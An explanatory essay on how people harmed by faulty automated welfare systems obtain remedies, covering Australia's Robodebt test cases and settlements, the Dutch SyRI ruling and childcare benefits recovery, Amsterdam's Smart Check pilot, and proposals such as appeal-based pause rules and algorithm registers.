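Even an office that decides every appeal it receives helps only the people who appealed. If a rule or formula is at fault, everyone else it affected needs a remedy too, and a successful appeal rarely gives them one.

A tribunal decides whether one decision about one person was right, and replaces it if it wasn't. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) points out that in Australia a court's reading of the law binds the government in later cases, but a tribunal's does not. An agency that loses at a tribunal can therefore cancel that person's debt and leave its software unchanged. The people who run the software may never hear why the agency lost. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies and found that some left tribunal cases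 mainly to their in-house lawyers.

Only 1.1% of Robodebts went through a formal internal review, according to government figures cited by Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020) in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*. That figure excludes the informal reassessments that staff often offered instead. Helping the other debtors required challenging the method used to calculate the debts.

### The test case that ended Robodebt

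Browne and Brumby-Rendell, lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, wanted a Federal Court ruling on income averaging, but Centrelink cancelled the debt of their first client, Madeleine Masterton, before the court could give one. Within a week of her filing, it reduced its demand from $3,725.04 to $602.87 (all amounts in Australian dollars). It then cancelled the rest by accepting the earnings she had originally declared.

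Deanna Amato's claim for interest kept the second case going, and in November 2019 the government agreed to court orders in her favor. The agreed reasons were that Centrelink had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, and that her own declarations showed she hadn't. No reasonable decision maker could have found a debt on that basis. The same reasoning applied to every debt calculated by averaging alone.

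The orders covered only Amato, who received $92 in interest. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) advised other debtors to phone Centrelink, find out how it had calculated their debt and ask for a refund. That would have limited refunds to people who read the news and felt able to call. Centrelink began checking its files and freezing repayments, but by early 2020 it had not said what it would do about the other debtors. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about $721 million to some 373,000 people, whether or not they had complained. In six years, individual appeals had produced a few hundred rulings against averaging.

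### Two class action settlements

A refund doesn't compensate people for the years they went without the money. The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action in November 2019, a week before the Amato orders, and the government settled it in 2021 for $112 million. Former debtors whose money the government had taken received a share without registering. The settlement averages less than $300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid.

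The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they were at least recklessly indifferent to the harm. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement after a mediation in July 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026.

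In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". He put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. Carney's count of 526,000 presumably covers a wider group. The government must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the $112 million: $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs.

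Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid some or all of a debt based wholly on averaging | $1,750 | None |
| Paid more than a later, proper calculation showed they owed | $1,750 | None |
| Paid nothing toward the debt | $1,000 | Evidence of harm |
| Paid no more than a later, proper calculation showed they owed | $1,000 | Evidence of harm |
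| Sent in income details after a Robodebt letter, and had a debt calculated from those | None | Not eligible |
| Was close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to | None; individual assessment only | Psychiatric illness caused by the death |

A claimant can receive up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness, up to $20,000 for other distress and inconvenience, and compensation for financial losses through an individual assessment. The claimant must supply evidence, often about events ten years ago. One objector told the court that people in hardship at the time had been least able to see a doctor or keep records. Beach expected the administrators to take missing documents into account.

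Some people objected to excluding those who had answered the first letter with their own records. A claimant could have spent weeks looking for old payslips and still get nothing. Beach accepted the exclusion because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against these people.

Unlike the 2021 settlement, the new one covers only people who registered. About 125,000 people did, roughly one in three of those eligible, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Beach said this rate was neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and acknowledged that many people in the group probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. He let late applicants in, but the settlement still leaves out people who did not respond, and the original scheme relied on people not responding. Any money left over returns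 to the government.

Omni Bridgeway, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, had put about $5.9 million into the case and asked for $71.25 million. Beach accepted that without Omni the victims would probably have got nothing beyond the first settlement, but allowed it $35 million. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that Omni is challenging that decision. If Omni wins the full amount, it would take another $36 million from the compensation fund, or about $290 for each registered claimant.

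In September 2026 parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, which exempts the payments from tax and benefit income tests. The government expected the money to reach victims before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. But the projections before the court had all fixed payments made by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the first Robodebts. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance.

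### Striking down the law behind SyRI

Robodebt's victims could challenge their debts in court. The Dutch SyRI system only flagged people for possible fraud, so its opponents challenged the legislation that allowed it. SyRI let municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies combine their data on an area's residents, including records of work, housing, debts and benefits. Software then applied a risk model to choose whom to flag. Dutch authorities had aimed the system at poorer neighborhoods.

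A group of civil rights organizations and two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They didn't have to find anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because the government didn't tell people they had been flagged. They mainly argued that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

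The state would not disclose the risk model, saying that fraudsters could adapt to it. It also denied using self-learning software, but the judges could not check this. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law had a legitimate aim, fighting benefit fraud, but did not balance it fairly against people's privacy. The court found that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough and risked discrimination against people in the neighborhoods the authorities chose. It declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

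The ruling stopped SyRI for everyone, including people who never knew that the system had flagged them. But it awarded no compensation, and it covered only one set of provisions, not fraud models in general. Rotterdam kept using its own model until 2021. Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that a government partnership had continued to profile neighborhoods in a reduced form. Parliament later passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, in force since 2025, which opponents call "Super SyRI".

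### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch state set up a compensation program for parents caught in the childcare benefits scandal. At the end of 2020 it promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim, however small the original debt. It also cancelled the parents' debts to public bodies and paid off many of their private debts.

A parent goes through up to four stages:

1. After a short check, officials decide whether she qualifies for the €30,000.
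2. A case handler reconstructs her benefit files year by year to see whether she is owed more.
3. If she lost more than the standard amounts cover, such as a house or a career, she can ask a separate committee to assess her actual losses. The government later added other routes for this, including one run by a foundation.
4. If she disagrees with a decision, she can object and then go to court.

Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, when registration closed, and the authority recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. It also had to examine many thousands who did not qualify. In 2020, officials expected to spend hundreds of millions of euros, but within a few years their estimates passed €5 billion.

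The authority could manage the short check but not the later stages. If reconstructing a family's files takes 80 hours, doing so for 70,000 applicants would take 5.6 million hours, or a year's work for 2,800 people, not counting the time needed to assess losses such as a career. Many parents waited well beyond the legal deadlines. Thousands went to court just to get a decision, and judges ordered the authority to pay penalties for each further day of delay. Staff then had to deal with the court cases as well as the files. Parents with a small debt and no other losses could be finished after the first stage, while the worst affected families waited longest.

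Acting earlier would have been far cheaper. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising it to compensate parents in one of the first groups of cases, but her superiors did not do so. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for the recovery operation.

The Australian settlement offers a similar choice between a quick standard sum and a slow assessment. The Dutch example suggests that the standard sum should be high enough that most people can reasonably accept it without going on to an assessment, and that the state should assess the most serious cases first.

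### Amsterdam's trial of a fairer model

It is easier to keep a faulty system out of use than to correct its decisions afterwards. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed a closer look, which caseworkers normally do. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* examined the project in 2025, with access to the city's documents and results.

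The city's developers chose a type of machine learning model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so they could see what drove a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 factors, such as earlier benefit applications and the applicant's assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias.

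The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though it did not use their nationality. The developers changed how much weight past cases had in training, and the difference largely disappeared in tests on old data. In 2023 the city ran the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications, while caseworkers also assessed them. Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, and it flagged more people instead of fewer. Bias had also returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project in November 2023.

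One likely reason is that the training data came from people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who were not typical of all applicants. Correcting a bias in that group may not correct it among new applicants. The pilot also had few people in each nationality and gender group, so part of the reversal may have been chance.

The welfare recipients' council had objected to the project before the pilot. To critics like these, the city was treating people who asked for help as suspects, and better data would not have solved that problem. They could also point out that the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on a model it abandoned.

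The designers could answer that the pilot did its job. Amsterdam learned during the pilot, rather than after years of use, that the model didn't work, while Rotterdam's model ranked people for investigation until auditors raised concerns. Amsterdam also went back to selection by caseworkers, who have their own biases and whom nobody tests as closely as a model. That is a good argument for testing the caseworkers too, but it doesn't show that the city needed a model. The pilot settled whether this model was fit to use, which a test on old data alone would have got wrong, but it couldn't answer the critics' question of whether to score applicants at all.

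### Australia's duties after the Royal Commission

Most of these remedies came after years of avoidable harm. An alternative is to oblige agencies to act on what they learn from appeals. Under Australia's 2024 tribunal law, senior members must report faults that recur across cases to the tribunal's president, who may notify ministers and agencies (Administrative Review Tribunal, *Systemic issues notices*). The tribunal lists two notices so far. The second, *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025), concerns hardship among families whose tax refunds the tax office automatically used to pay off alleged benefit debts.

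The first notice came from a dispute over "income apportionment", a practice that affected up to 1.7 million people and debts of about $2.9 billion. Until 2020 Centrelink divided pay evenly over the days a payslip covered, even if those days fell in two benefit fortnights. If a woman earned $700 in a week and a new fortnight began on the Thursday, Centrelink would count $300 in the first fortnight and $400 in the second, even if she had worked only on the weekend. The government conceded in 2023 that this had been unlawful. If nobody could show when a person had earned their pay, it switched to counting the pay in the fortnight they received it.

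Matthew Chaplin, a former grocery worker whose payslips did not show which days he had worked, challenged the new method as well. That method had reduced his debt from $911.98 to $806.16. In August 2024 a three-member tribunal panel rejected both his reading of the law and the department's, but the department announced that it would keep using its own reading in other cases. In December the tribunal's president asked in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024) whether an agency should apply a tribunal's interpretation in later cases instead of its own.

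This looked like Robodebt again, but this time the department disagreed in public, the dispute went to court, and most recovery and reviews of the affected debts had been paused by late 2023. In March 2025 the Department of Social Services (2025) said that people with compelling personal reasons could still ask for a decision. The department resumed work after the Full Federal Court accepted its method in July 2025, by two judges to one. The High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal in June 2026, according to the lawyers' journal LSJ (2026).

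A strict duty to follow every tribunal ruling would therefore have made the department recalculate a huge number of debts using an interpretation that the courts later rejected. A duty to either follow a ruling or promptly appeal it avoids this, especially if the agency stops collecting in the meantime. Robodebt would have breached that duty, since the department neither followed the rulings against averaging nor appealed them. In the apportionment dispute, pausing caused the government some delay and left some people waiting more than a year and a half for an answer.

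A legislature can settle every case at once in the agency's favor. Twenty days after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's case, and before it ruled, the Australian Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which made both methods lawful for past debts. The act also provides for waivers of small debts and for payments of $200 to $600 to people affected by apportionment.

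Rudge and O'Donovan consider these payments inadequate for most debts, because the amounts are based on averages and the cap is the same however large the debt. In a sample of affected debts, switching methods reduced the total by about 7%. The median debt was $330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, and 7% of that is $23, so many people will receive more than they were overcharged. But someone with a $20,000 debt and an average error would have been overcharged by $1,400 and could get no more than $600. Anyone who accepts a payment must also release the government from all liability, which Rudge and O'Donovan worry could block appeals by people with criminal convictions. Prosecutors have identified 159 people prosecuted between 2018 and 2023 whose debts involved apportionment.

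Other reforms have moved more slowly. The Ombudsman's investigators found that none of the four agencies had a public strategy for learning from tribunal cases. The agencies made especially little use of cases they had settled, even though agencies are most likely to settle the cases they expect to lose. The Ombudsman recommended that agencies report to their senior executives every quarter on how often the tribunal overturned their decisions, how many cases they settled and which issues recurred. Those reports would be internal, so the public would still not see the figures.

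The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as still "ongoing" in November 2024, along with the recommendation to stop collecting debts that people are disputing. The government had not restored the six-year limit on recovering old debts when Rudge and O'Donovan wrote.

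### Pausing a system, looking back and publishing registers

None of the Australian reforms requires an agency to stop using a system after losing too many appeals. The EU's AI Act will come closest, by requiring organizations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

A threshold based on all appeals would not have stopped Robodebt, because the department lost appeals against its older debts about as often as appeals against Robodebt debts. Counting losses by reason would have worked better, because the department lost about four in five appeals in which the legality of averaging came up. A workable rule might require an agency to pause a method once it has lost, say, 15 of the last 20 decisions on the same point, unless it appeals one of them. The rule would have to count cases the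 agency settles shortly before a hearing, such as Masterton's, or the agency could stay below the threshold by settling with its strongest opponents.

Pausing a faulty system protects people only from new errors, so the agency also needs a look-back review to correct past ones. Michigan's review of fraud findings that nobody had appealed and Australia's refunds both worked because the agency could search its own files for the faulty method. Carney had difficulty counting Robodebt appeals, which shows why an agency should record which rule or software version produced each decision. Equifax has the same problem when a deleted debt reappears and it has to reconstruct the history from several systems.

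Public registers help outsiders find out that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki started registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. Entries typically describe a system's purpose, its data and the role of staff. The British government made similar records compulsory for its departments in 2024, but The Guardian reported late that year that no department had added one since the requirement began. The AI Act will require European public authorities to register their high-risk systems in an EU database.

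A campaign group can use a register entry to find out which system to ask about. Entries normally omit how many people the system flagged and how many decisions were overturned, so one would not have revealed that the tribunal kept rejecting Robodebts. Registers would be much more useful to people deciding whether to bring a case if they included the reversal rate by reason and the date of the last random audit.

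### What only an individual challenge can find out

Collective remedies depend on someone with money and time. The SyRI challenge took almost two years even with several organizations behind it, and Omni's funding was critical to the second Robodebt settlement. Legal aid lawyers needed two clients before they got a ruling on averaging. A system that harms a few hundred people with small debts may never attract a campaign or a funder, so a regulator takes a risk by leaving all correction to the courts.

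A collective remedy also sorts people by what the agency's records show. The settlement's administrators could see from the records that someone had repaid a debt, but not that she had skipped meals to do it. A ruling on averaging can't help someone like Ms H either, because her tax data showed the wrong dates of employment and even a perfect formula would have given her the wrong debt.

Individual cases also provide the facts for collective ones. Averaging had overstated Amato's income for the relevant fortnights almost fourfold, and Centrelink checked with her employer and bank only after she sued.
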